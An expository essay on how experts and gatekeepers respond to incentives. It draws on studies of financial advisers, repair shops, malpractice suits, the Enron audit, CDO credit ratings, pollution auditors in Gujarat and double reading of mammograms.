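Commissions can still harm clients. The Indian agents changed their recommendations as soon as one commission became public, which is hard to explain by sincere belief. Firms that depend on commissions may also prefer to hire people who believe in expensive funds, or teach their advisers to believe in them. Those advisers could be sincere, but their beliefs would still result from the commissions.

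A duty of loyalty does not prevent honest mistakes, because an adviser who invests his client's money as he invests his own is already loyal. The duty of care ought to help, since a competent adviser should know how much a 1% annual cost reduces a client's savings over 20 years. But the 2020 exemption defines care by what a prudent person "acting in a like capacity" would do. If most advisers buy expensive funds even for themselves, an adviser who recommends one can argue that he acted as any prudent colleague would.

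## Reputation, complaints and malpractice suits

A fiduciary duty protects a client only if breaking it costs the adviser something. Lost customers, complaints and lawsuits can impose that cost, though only after the client has suffered the harm. They deter an expert who cares only about money if

G < p × L,

where G is his gain from cheating, p is the chance that someone finds out, and L is what he then loses. Suppose a mechanic makes $300 from a needless repair and would lose $10,000 in future profit if customers learned of it. Any chance of discovery above 3% keeps him honest. If the chance is only 0.1%, he would have to stand to lose $300,000, which may be more than his garage is worth.

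Clients often have only a tiny chance of discovering that they bought something unnecessary when it is a credence good, which they can't judge even after buying it. For example, a car owner who paid for a cooler the car didn't need sees no reason to complain, because the car works.

Deterrence is weaker still if customers also blame honest experts when things go wrong. Suppose customers turn against the mechanic 5% of the time when he cheats and 3% of the time when he doesn't, because cars break down for many reasons. Cheating then adds only two percentage points to his risk, so its expected cost is $200 rather than $500, and the needless repair is profitable. Fear of complaints can even encourage overtreatment, since a new cooler is less likely to leak next month than a repaired one.

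### Customers who come back

Customers reward experts for results they can see and like, which may not be honest ones. Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2001) found that car owners in California were 30% more likely to return to an emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives an inspector who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient, even though the inspections exist to protect everyone's air.

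The prospect of repeat business made no significant difference to how mechanics treated the customer in Henry Schneider's undercover garage visits. A regular customer is worth more to a garage, but a mechanic who sells her a needless repair risks losing her only if she finds out. Wanting her to come back also doesn't help a mechanic who isn't able to find the fault. However, Rasch and Waibel found that German garages with little concern for their reputation had a stronger incentive to overcharge.

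A good reputation is also worth less when competition has cut the profit on future work. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which sellers could build reputations. There was more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

### A loose memory module and a wrong guess

The internet lets customers look up both their problem and the expert's reputation. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested both kinds of information with identical laptops whose memory modules they had slightly loosened. This fault makes a laptop beep and show a black screen. A website that explains the beeps lists the memory as the most likely cause and the main board as the second most likely. A repairer who opens the laptop can see the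 fault at once and only has to push the modules back in.

Between November 2015 and July 2016, undercover customers took the laptops to 119 German repair shops. They emailed some shops beforehand to say what they thought was wrong, or how much they would pay without further discussion.

| What the email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| The memory may be at fault (correct) | €45 |
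| The main board may be at fault (wrong) | €67 |
| Go ahead if it costs under €50 | €47 |
| Go ahead if it costs under €200 | €87 |

The €67 average excludes one bill for €450, which would raise it to about €85. The wrong guess and the higher limit raised the price substantially, but the correct guess and the lower limit had no statistically significant effect. Honest confusion is an unlikely explanation, since 26 of the 30 shops that Kerschbamer and colleagues later surveyed said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not lengthen the repair. Shops claimed to have done unrelated work in 10 of the 46 visits with a wrong guess or the higher limit, compared with 5 of the other 71.

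Kerschbamer and colleagues advise customers to keep a rough self-diagnosis to themselves. The average cost of sharing one depends on how often the website the customer consults is wrong. In this case the website's first suggestion was correct, but even a customer who repeated it gained nothing by doing so.

### What a star rating reveals

Online ratings were more useful. In 2017 undercover customers took the same kind of laptop to the 58 Berlin repair shops that had at least three reviews. Every shop fixed it. Shops with above-median ratings charged an average of €43, compared with €60 at the others. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

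This is surprising, because reviewers could not have known whether they had paid for needless work. Two research assistants each classified about 3,000 reviews of the shops and found that complaints about unfriendliness and failed repairs explained the star ratings best. Comments on price mattered less. Perhaps shops that take care with customers also bill them honestly. If so, ratings could become less informative as dishonest shops learn to be friendly.

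In the earlier visits, shops with bad reviews raised their prices more than other shops did when the customer guessed wrongly or set a high limit. That looks more like taking advantage of ignorance than simply being expensive.

Fake reviews are a further problem. The review site Yelp uses software to recommend reviews it considers reliable, which were only 23% of those for the Berlin shops. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less, while shops with more positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend charged more. Customers may therefore do better to avoid shops that buy positive reviews, though 58 shops are too few to be sure.

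The laptop repair was also easy for reviewers to judge, since any customer can see whether a computer starts. A patient reviewing her surgeon often can't even tell whether the operation worked.

### Financial advisers who find another firm

Anyone can look up an American financial adviser's disciplinary record on BrokerCheck, a free website run by the industry's self-regulator. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used it to follow 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They counted only six of the 23 kinds of entry as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and departures after allegations. About 7% of advisers had at least one such entry. The median settlement was $40,000.

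Firms punished misconduct fairly severely. Of the advisers involved, 48% left their firm in the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, slightly fewer than the 52% of other advisers who left. So out of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, 52 stayed at their firm, 21 joined another firm and 27 left the industry. About nine in 100 advisers leave the industry each year without new misconduct, so roughly 18 of the 27 left because of it.

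The 21 who moved typically joined less desirable firms that paid less. Even so, advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and 27% of them had two or more entries. Egan and colleagues calculate that only about 2% would have had that many if misconduct were just bad luck.

Firms differ greatly in how much misconduct they tolerate, so some hire financial advisers who have a record of it. In 2015 nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA. Advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct tended to join firms that employed many advisers with records. Those firms were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence, so an adviser who worked there had less to lose by cheating again.

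Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms specialise in clients who don't check. Savers who look up their advisers and choose firms with clean records give those firms a reason to prevent misconduct, but savers who have never heard of BrokerCheck don't. Misconduct was indeed more common at firms that advise ordinary households, and 19% more frequent in counties with below-average incomes and education than in those above average on both. Egan and colleagues don't consider this evidence conclusive. The true gap may be larger, since clients who don't notice they have been cheated don't file complaints.

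Publicity seems to have changed which advisers some firms employed. The 2016 paper named the 20 large firms with the highest share of advisers with misconduct records. That share later fell from about 12.3% to 11%, according to an interview with Egan, the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024). The share at the next 20 firms, which were not named, hardly changed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024) describe the fall as a 10% reduction in misconduct in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*. But a firm can also lower its share by dismissing an adviser whom another firm then hires, which does not protect that adviser's next clients.

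A stricter legal duty might not help much either. Egan points out in the interview that advisers with misconduct records have usually already broken a weaker standard.

### Which injuries lead to malpractice claims

Patients injured by a negligent doctor can sue, but few do. The Harvard Medical Practice Study had doctors review the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. They found 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they had chosen the records, the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Most of the claims they found were for patients whose records showed no negligent injury, in the reviewers' judgment.

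Many injured patients probably never learned that anyone had made a mistake, since illness can also cause a bad outcome. Others may not have found a lawyer to take their case. A lawyer on a one-third contingency fee would earn $20,000 from a $60,000 claim, which may not cover the cost of his time and the medical experts he needs.

These figures imply that malpractice suits only weakly deter negligence. American malpractice payments averaged $371,054 between 2005 and 2014, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims*. If 2% of negligent injuries led to a payment of that size, the average cost per negligent injury would be about $7,400, and the doctor's insurer would normally pay it. The distress of being sued may matter more to doctors than the money, but careful doctors face it too. *Medical Malpractice in Neurosurgery*, a study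 of Dutch claims, estimates that a neurosurgeon in the Netherlands can expect a claim about every six and a half years. Insurers, who are not independent judges, denied liability in 59% of the cases.

Malpractice claims still provide some information about individual doctors. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) examined 66,426 claims paid over ten years and found that 32% of them were against about 1% of American doctors, each of whom had at least two. If the claims had fallen at random on the roughly 870,000 doctors these percentages imply, only about 7% would have gone to doctors with more than one.

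Specialty explains some of the concentration, since neurosurgeons face far more risk than psychiatrists. After adjusting for such differences, doctors with three paid claims were still three times as likely to have another as doctors with one, and had a 24% chance of another within two years. They may be worse doctors, treat sicker patients or be ruder to them. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* also raises the possibility that lawyers are readier to sue a doctor who has paid before. Only 3% of the paid claims ended in a court verdict for the patient, and a settlement doesn't prove negligence.

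Hospitals could use these records to find doctors who need retraining or supervision, but Studdert and colleagues say that few do. Studdert fears that hospitals would instead dismiss the doctors and make them "someone else's problem", as financial firms do with their advisers.

### Defensive medicine

In defensive medicine, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan he considers nearly useless, because a missed tumour could bring a claim and an unnecessary scan almost never does. Experts in the laboratory responded to a one-sided penalty in the same way, overtreating when their diagnoses were uncertain.

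The effect of the threat of malpractice suits on medical care is hard to measure because nearly all American patients can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the military health system, where some patients cannot.

| | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Serving members of the forces | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Families and retired members | Can sue | Can sue |

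Serving members of the military could not sue over their care at military hospitals, but their families and retired members could. Frakes and Gruber measured how much less care serving members received at military hospitals than at civilian ones, then subtracted the same gap for families and retired members, since most other differences between the hospitals should affect both groups. They also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved serving members to places where they could sue. Both methods showed that hospital patients who could not sue received about 5% less care, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). These patients had 22% less diagnostic testing.

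Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so they usually gain nothing from ordering an extra test. The threat of a lawsuit might have a larger effect on doctors who are paid for each test, because it gives them a second reason to order one, or a smaller effect, because they would have ordered the test anyway. A 5% saving would be useful, but it suggests that defensive medicine explains only a small part of the high cost of American health care.

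Frakes and Gruber did not find that military hospital patients who could not sue were more likely to die or return to hospital, though they did not regard this as conclusive. *The Practice of Cranial Neurosurgery and the Malpractice Liability Environment*, a study of American brain surgery, found that a more aggressive legal climate went with higher hospital charges but not with fewer deaths. Neither result shows that doctors would stay careful if nobody could sue them. Military hospitals can discipline their own doctors, and serving members tend to be young and healthy, so a careless decision is less likely to kill them.

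## Why auditors and credit rating agencies failed

Auditors and credit rating agencies are supposed to protect investors before harm occurs, while lawsuits and bad reviews come afterward. An auditor checks a company's accounts and certifies that they give a fair picture, and a credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. In most cases, the company being judged chooses and pays the auditor or agency.

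### A reputation pledged for every client

In theory, the risk to its reputation keeps a gatekeeper from lying, even though this arrangement seems to encourage it. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls gatekeepers "reputational intermediaries", according to a review of his book *Gatekeepers*. A gatekeeper earns a reputation by certifying, over many years, only what it reasonably believes. It can then pledge that reputation to vouch for a company investors know little about. If it lies for one client and investors find out, its certification becomes worthless to all its other clients.

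The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had much more to lose by approving false accounts than a mechanic has by selling one needless repair. In 2000, it earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. If approving false accounts created even a 1% chance of destroying the firm, the expected loss would be $90 million of revenue a year, more than Enron paid.

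Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that Andersen stood by Enron's accounts until about a month before Enron failed. He thought some managers would always overstate their profits, so the question was why gatekeepers such as Andersen had not caught them.

### How Enron hid its debts

Enron wanted to borrow without showing the debt to investors, so it set up separate entities to do the borrowing. Under the accounting rules of the time, it could leave such an entity out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled it and put up at least 3% of its capital. For example, an entity could borrow $97 million, take $3 million from an outsider and buy an asset from Enron for $100 million. Enron would receive the cash, and the $97 million debt would not appear in its accounts.

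The rule makes sense only if the outsider can lose the $3 million. An Enron employee ran an entity called Chewco, where cash from an Enron partnership secured more than half of the supposedly independent money. Enron should therefore have included Chewco in its accounts, along with the partnership Chewco had invested in.

Other entities promised to compensate Enron if its investments lost value, but they depended largely on Enron's own shares to pay. When the investments and Enron's share price both fell in 2001, the entities could not pay. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of the partnerships behind these deals and made at least $30 million from them.

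On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in its shareholders' equity. In November it corrected several years of accounts, which removed nearly $600 million of past profit. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Andersen's defenders point out that Enron deceived the auditors about Chewco and that Andersen withdrew its approval once it learned the truth. Auditors test only a sample of transactions, because testing every one would cost too much, so a determined client can fool an honest auditor.

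That defence doesn't cover the deals that Andersen's own specialist had questioned. Carl Bass belonged to a group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He objected to Enron's treatment of several deals, but the partners in charge of the audit overruled him. Some of their memos recorded him as agreeing. In March 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen took him off its work for the company.

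A month earlier, senior partners had discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but they thought it could end up paying them $100 million a year in fees, and they kept it.

### Why a partner would risk the firm

An audit partner who depends on a single large client has different interests from his colleagues, but the reputation argument treats the firm as one person. Suppose a firm has 1,000 partners who earn $500,000 a year on average. One of them earns $800,000 because he looks after a client that brings the firm $5 million in annual profit. The client wants him to approve false accounts and will leave if he refuses. If he agrees, there is a 5% chance that the scandal will destroy the firm.

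| | All partners together | Partner in charge of the client |
|---|---|---|
| Annual loss if he refuses | $5 million | $300,000 |
| Expected annual loss if he agrees | $25 million | $40,000 |

When a client wants questionable accounting approved, the audit firm should refuse, but the partner who handles the client is better off agreeing, even if the firm's collapse would leave him with no income. Most of the risk falls on partners who have never met the client. They could protect themselves by giving the final word to someone like Carl Bass, the Andersen accounting specialist who objected to Enron's accounting, but Andersen did not do this.

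Consulting fees gave auditors more to lose if they displeased a client. Andersen's consulting business had become more profitable per partner than its accounting and tax work, according to Auburn University's Harbert College of Business, and more than half of the $52 million Enron paid Andersen was for services other than the audit. A client can threaten to cut consulting work much more easily than it can threaten to dismiss its auditor, because it has to tell investors about a dismissal, and they may wonder why, but it can cut consulting without telling anyone.

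Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that during the 1990s gatekeepers came to expect lower legal costs and larger rewards from giving in to managers. In 1994 the Supreme Court stopped investors from suing firms that had merely aided a fraud, and in 1995 Congress made investors' lawsuits harder to bring. More companies then had to correct their accounts, as one would expect if Coffee is right. But managers also had more reason to inflate profits in those years, because more of their pay came in share options, so one cannot tell from the timing alone how much the auditors' incentives mattered. Coffee also warns that Enron was too unusual to prove that gatekeepers failed in general.

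Andersen also had reason to think its reputation could survive a scandal. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Most of Andersen's clients stayed. Large companies had only five big audit firms to choose from, and the other four had approved bad accounts too.

### The end of Andersen

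Andersen staff shredded Enron documents in October 2001 as investigators closed in on the company. In the three days after the firm admitted this in January 2002, its other clients' share prices fell, especially those of companies audited by the Houston office that had handled Enron. Investors apparently trusted Andersen's audits less, so its reputation suffered as the theory predicts, but too late to help Enron's shareholders.

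Prosecutors indicted the whole firm of Arthur Andersen in March 2002, despite warnings that this would destroy it. According to *Andersen's Fall From Grace*, the firm's record of regulatory trouble and its refusal to admit guilt strengthened the case for indicting it. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. It had employed about 85,000 people, few of whom had worked on Enron. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

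The surviving firms learned that a scandal could destroy them, but prosecutors also learned how much damage a firm's collapse does. With only four large firms left, losing another would leave many companies with almost no choice of auditor. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four, admitted selling illegal tax shelters, and the government accepted $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit oversight board

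Until 2002, American auditors largely supervised themselves. Their professional association set auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. That year, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act transferred supervision to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that sets standards, inspects audits, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

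The Act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required a new partner to take over each audit at least every five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor. These rules weaken a partner's ties to a client like Enron, although the audited company still pays the auditor.

In a later paper, *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, Coffee argues that gatekeepers serve investors but in practice management hires them, so firms compete by cutting costs rather than by doing better audits. He wants public grades for auditors and more power for shareholders to replace them. He writes that reforms that leave the relationship between auditors and management unchanged are "only re-arranging the deck chairs on the Titanic".

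The board's staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately picks many risky ones. Weak evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong.

Inspections also work only if firms can't prepare for them. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which gave it time to improve the paperwork. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for this.

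The board's independence depends on the SEC, which appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. The board's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair's Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025). CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) reports that the SEC appointed four new members in January 2026 and kept only one existing member. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four big firms the board inspects.

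The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and, according to CFO Dive, the board's budget by 9.4%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (2026) predicts that the new members will regulate more moderately and give more weight to the profession's views. Like a practitioner on a licensing board, Logothetis should be good at recognising bad work but may be reluctant to punish former colleagues.

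According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, and thinks the board could then inspect more audits. Andersen's internal discussions would have led an inspector to Enron. But partners who expect the regulator to read their assessments have a reason to write milder ones. In June 2026 Logothetis warned that the board could become obsolete if it did not change within three to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026).

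### How risky mortgages became AAA bonds

Credit rating agencies failed on a larger scale than Andersen did. From 2000 to 2007, banks put thousands of American mortgages at a time into pools and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the top one lost nothing until losses had wiped out every tranche below it. A pool of risky mortgages could therefore support a large top tranche with the highest rating, AAA.

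Banks then repeated the process by pooling lower tranches from many mortgage securities and dividing the new pool into tranches, most of which also received AAA ratings. The resulting security is one kind of collateralised debt obligation (CDO).

The safety of the top tranche depends on whether the loans fail separately or together. In a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, the senior tranche loses money only if both fail, while the junior tranche loses money if either does.

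| | Senior tranche loses | Junior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|
| The bonds fail independently | 1% | 19% |
| If one fails, the other has a 40% chance of failing | 4% | 16% |
| The bonds always fail together | 10% | 10% |

If the bonds are independent, the chance that both fail is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always fail together, the senior tranche is as risky as either bond alone. The bonds are equally risky in all three rows, so an analyst who estimates each bond's risk perfectly can still misjudge the senior tranche's risk by a factor of ten.

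Borrowers who default because of illness or divorce do so largely independently of one another, but a nationwide fall in house prices can lead many to default at once. Few people default while prices are rising, because they can sell the house and repay the loan. Data from the boom years were therefore little help in estimating how many borrowers would default together in a slump.

### Shopping for a rating

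Until the early 1970s, the large rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. Then they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years one agency paid by issuers and another paid by investors rated the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's ratings were higher on average during those years. S&P's ratings rose after it switched, which eliminated the difference. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had more to gain by being generous.

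The CDO market gave issuers even more power over the agencies. Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that a bank could test a planned CDO on an agency's own software before asking for a rating. If the bank didn't like the agency's assessment, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to a rival.

Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose 70% of a CDO deserves an AAA rating, and three agencies estimate the share at 65%, 70% and 75%. The bank hires the third, so investors see only the estimate that is too high, even though the three estimates are correct on average.

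In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence of this in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Tranches that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe, according to a summary by Ichimura (2009). Perhaps the banks stopped looking once one agency gave them the rating they wanted.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that more competition made ratings worse instead of disciplining the agencies. As a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave companies higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Perhaps smaller future profits gave them less reason to protect their reputations, as with the sellers in the laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues.

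Some buyers did not mind generous ratings either. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a bank could profit from an AAA rating that its own staff doubted.

### Above the agency's own model

The ratings proved badly wrong. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011). By October 2008, CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

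*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings that one of the three largest agencies gave 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The model calculated how much of each CDO could safely be rated AAA, but analysts could depart from the result. In 84% of cases, they rated a larger share AAA than the model allowed. The average increase was 12.1 percentage points, according to the paper's 2009 draft.

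| | AAA share according to the model | Added by analysts | AAA share investors saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth of CDOs with the highest model results | 85.3% | About zero | 85.3% |

Analysts might have had good reasons to depart from the model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance against losses, but Griffin and Tang found that these did not explain the increases. CDOs with larger increases also had worse downgrades later, so the analysts do not seem to have known anything important that the model left out.

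The agency also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang calculate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, those tranches would on average have received BBB, one of the lowest ratings that investors still consider reasonably safe. In the draft, they estimate the difference in value at about $86 billion across the 916 CDOs.

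### Did the agencies make an honest mistake?

The agencies said they had made the same forecasting error as everyone else. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated the crisis. The banks' losses support his claim, since Citigroup and Merrill Lynch would hardly have kept tens of billions of dollars of CDOs they expected to fail. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard student's thesis on 735 CDOs, also partly supports it. The thesis mainly blames the poor mortgages of 2006 and 2007, and finds that the agencies relied too heavily on their models.

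Analysts often rated CDOs higher than their models allowed, and they added most to the CDOs that performed worst. A shared error about house prices could explain why the models were too optimistic, but not these adjustments. Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, but the adjustments mostly favoured the bank that was paying. In another study, Griffin and Tang found that the agency's monitoring staff, who reviewed CDOs after the sale, judged them more accurately than the staff who had first rated them and dealt with the issuers.

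None of this proves the analysts were lying. SEC investigators examined more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". An analyst who works with the same bankers every month, and whose employer loses the fee if they go to another agency, may sincerely come to think that the bankers' CDO deserves the benefit of the doubt. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims that it had inflated ratings, without admitting that it had broken the law.

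### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Historical comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of payment from other differences between gatekeepers. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

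The ordinary audit system was largely a sham. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but engineers from independent colleges measured the smoke again and found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of factories, perhaps because a narrow pass attracted less attention than a spotless result.

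Gujarat already had some of the protections that reformers recommend elsewhere. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. When Congress was debating Sarbanes-Oxley, three former SEC chairmen urged it to require companies to change auditors regularly. The Gujarat results suggest that such a rule achieves little if the next auditor also needs to please the factory.

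The experiment changed four things for the chosen factories:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

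At factories under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all pollution readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones released less water pollution. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are given less weight. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to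 about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although other things may have changed that year. Each change probably also depends on the others. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody rechecked his readings, and an auditor chosen by the factory would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

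Pollution is unusually easy to recheck, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney a few days later with the same equipment. Nobody can test a CDO's rating that quickly, since the defaults that would show it was wrong may take years to occur. At Enron, much of the dispute was over whether a deal had moved any risk to an outsider, and a second auditor would have needed Bass's expertise to settle it.

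## How expert colleagues check one another

Carl Bass could see what was wrong with Enron's accounts because he knew as much about accounting as the partners who had approved them. But they overruled him, so a check by an expert colleague also depends on what the colleague can do after finding a fault. Medicine has the best evidence on both finding faults and acting on them, because hospitals have many ways for doctors to check one another and breast screening programmes have measured how well one of them works.

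### What each checker can see and do

| | What the checker sees | The checker's power | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The patient and any records she brings | Can only advise her | The patient, and often not her first doctor |
| Double reading of scans | The same scan, and sometimes the first reader's verdict | Can ask for more tests or force a discussion | The screening service, while the patient hears only the final decision |
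| Hospital case conference | Scans, test results and the treating doctor's account | Can recommend a treatment | The doctors present |
| Privileging committee | A doctor's training, references and past results | Can limit or end his right to work at the hospital | The hospital, usually in confidence |
| Expert witness | The records that both sides have gathered | Can persuade a judge or jury | The public, unless the case settles |

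A second opinion protects only patients who ask for one, and a patient who trusts her doctor has little reason to. At a case conference, doctors from several specialties discuss her treatment, but they depend heavily on what her own doctor tells them.

A hospital's privileging committee decides which procedures each doctor may perform there. It can compare a surgeon's results across many patients, so it has the best chance of noticing a pattern. It can also stop him from operating. But the hospital earns money from his operations, and the committee's members may have worked with him for years.

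Expert witnesses often see the fullest record, but only after the patient has come to harm. Each side in an American lawsuit picks and pays its own witnesses, so a lawyer can keep looking until he finds one who agrees with him, much as banks shopped for credit ratings.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two radiologists each miss a tumour with probability p, and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss it is

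p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. The second radiologist still finds 90% of all tumours, but misses 55% of those the first missed. Their errors may be correlated because they trained in the same place and learned the same habits, or because some tumours are hard for anyone to see.

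Silence can do as much damage as correlated errors. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are independent, but the second is afraid of offending his senior colleague and mentions only half of the tumours that he alone noticed. Both miss 1% of tumours and his silence hides another 4.5%, so 5.5% go untreated. Peer checking therefore works only if colleagues can safely report what they find.

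An expert who checks a colleague's work must be about as competent as that colleague. If two doctors each miss 10% of tumours and their errors are independent, both will miss 1%, but if the second doctor misses 40%, both will miss 4%. The checker also needs access to the facts, because even an excellent surgeon who reads only a colleague's summary cannot notice what it leaves out. Their interests must be separate too, because a partner who shares the fee for a needless operation loses money by objecting to it.

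The formula assumes that the first expert is trying to get the answer right. If he is lying, the patient depends entirely on the second.

### Two readers for each mammogram

According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, two readers normally examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) in Europe and an arbiter settles disagreements, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists who could not see each other's verdicts. The service recalled a woman for more tests if either radiologist asked for it.

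The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Both missed a further 168, most of which came to light in the two years before the next screening. The first reader therefore missed 29% of the 866 cancers, and both missed 19%. If the readers were equally good and their errors independent, both would have missed only about 8%. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.54. The true correlation is probably lower, because some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the screening.

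The second reader also caused 530 false alarms, or more than six for each extra cancer. An arbiter can prevent many of these. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covered 805,206 women in England. Of the 7,055 cancers found, the second reader caught 627 that the first had missed. At least one reader wanted to recall 6.19% of the women, but arbitration reduced this to 4.08%, lower than the 4.76% that the first reader alone would have recalled.

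In both countries, the extra cancers tended to be smaller and less aggressive. Some might never have caused harm, so a second reader may also lead to some overtreatment.

The checker's competence matters too. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of eight radiologists, second readers found 37 cancers that the first readers missed, and two breast specialists found 25 of those.

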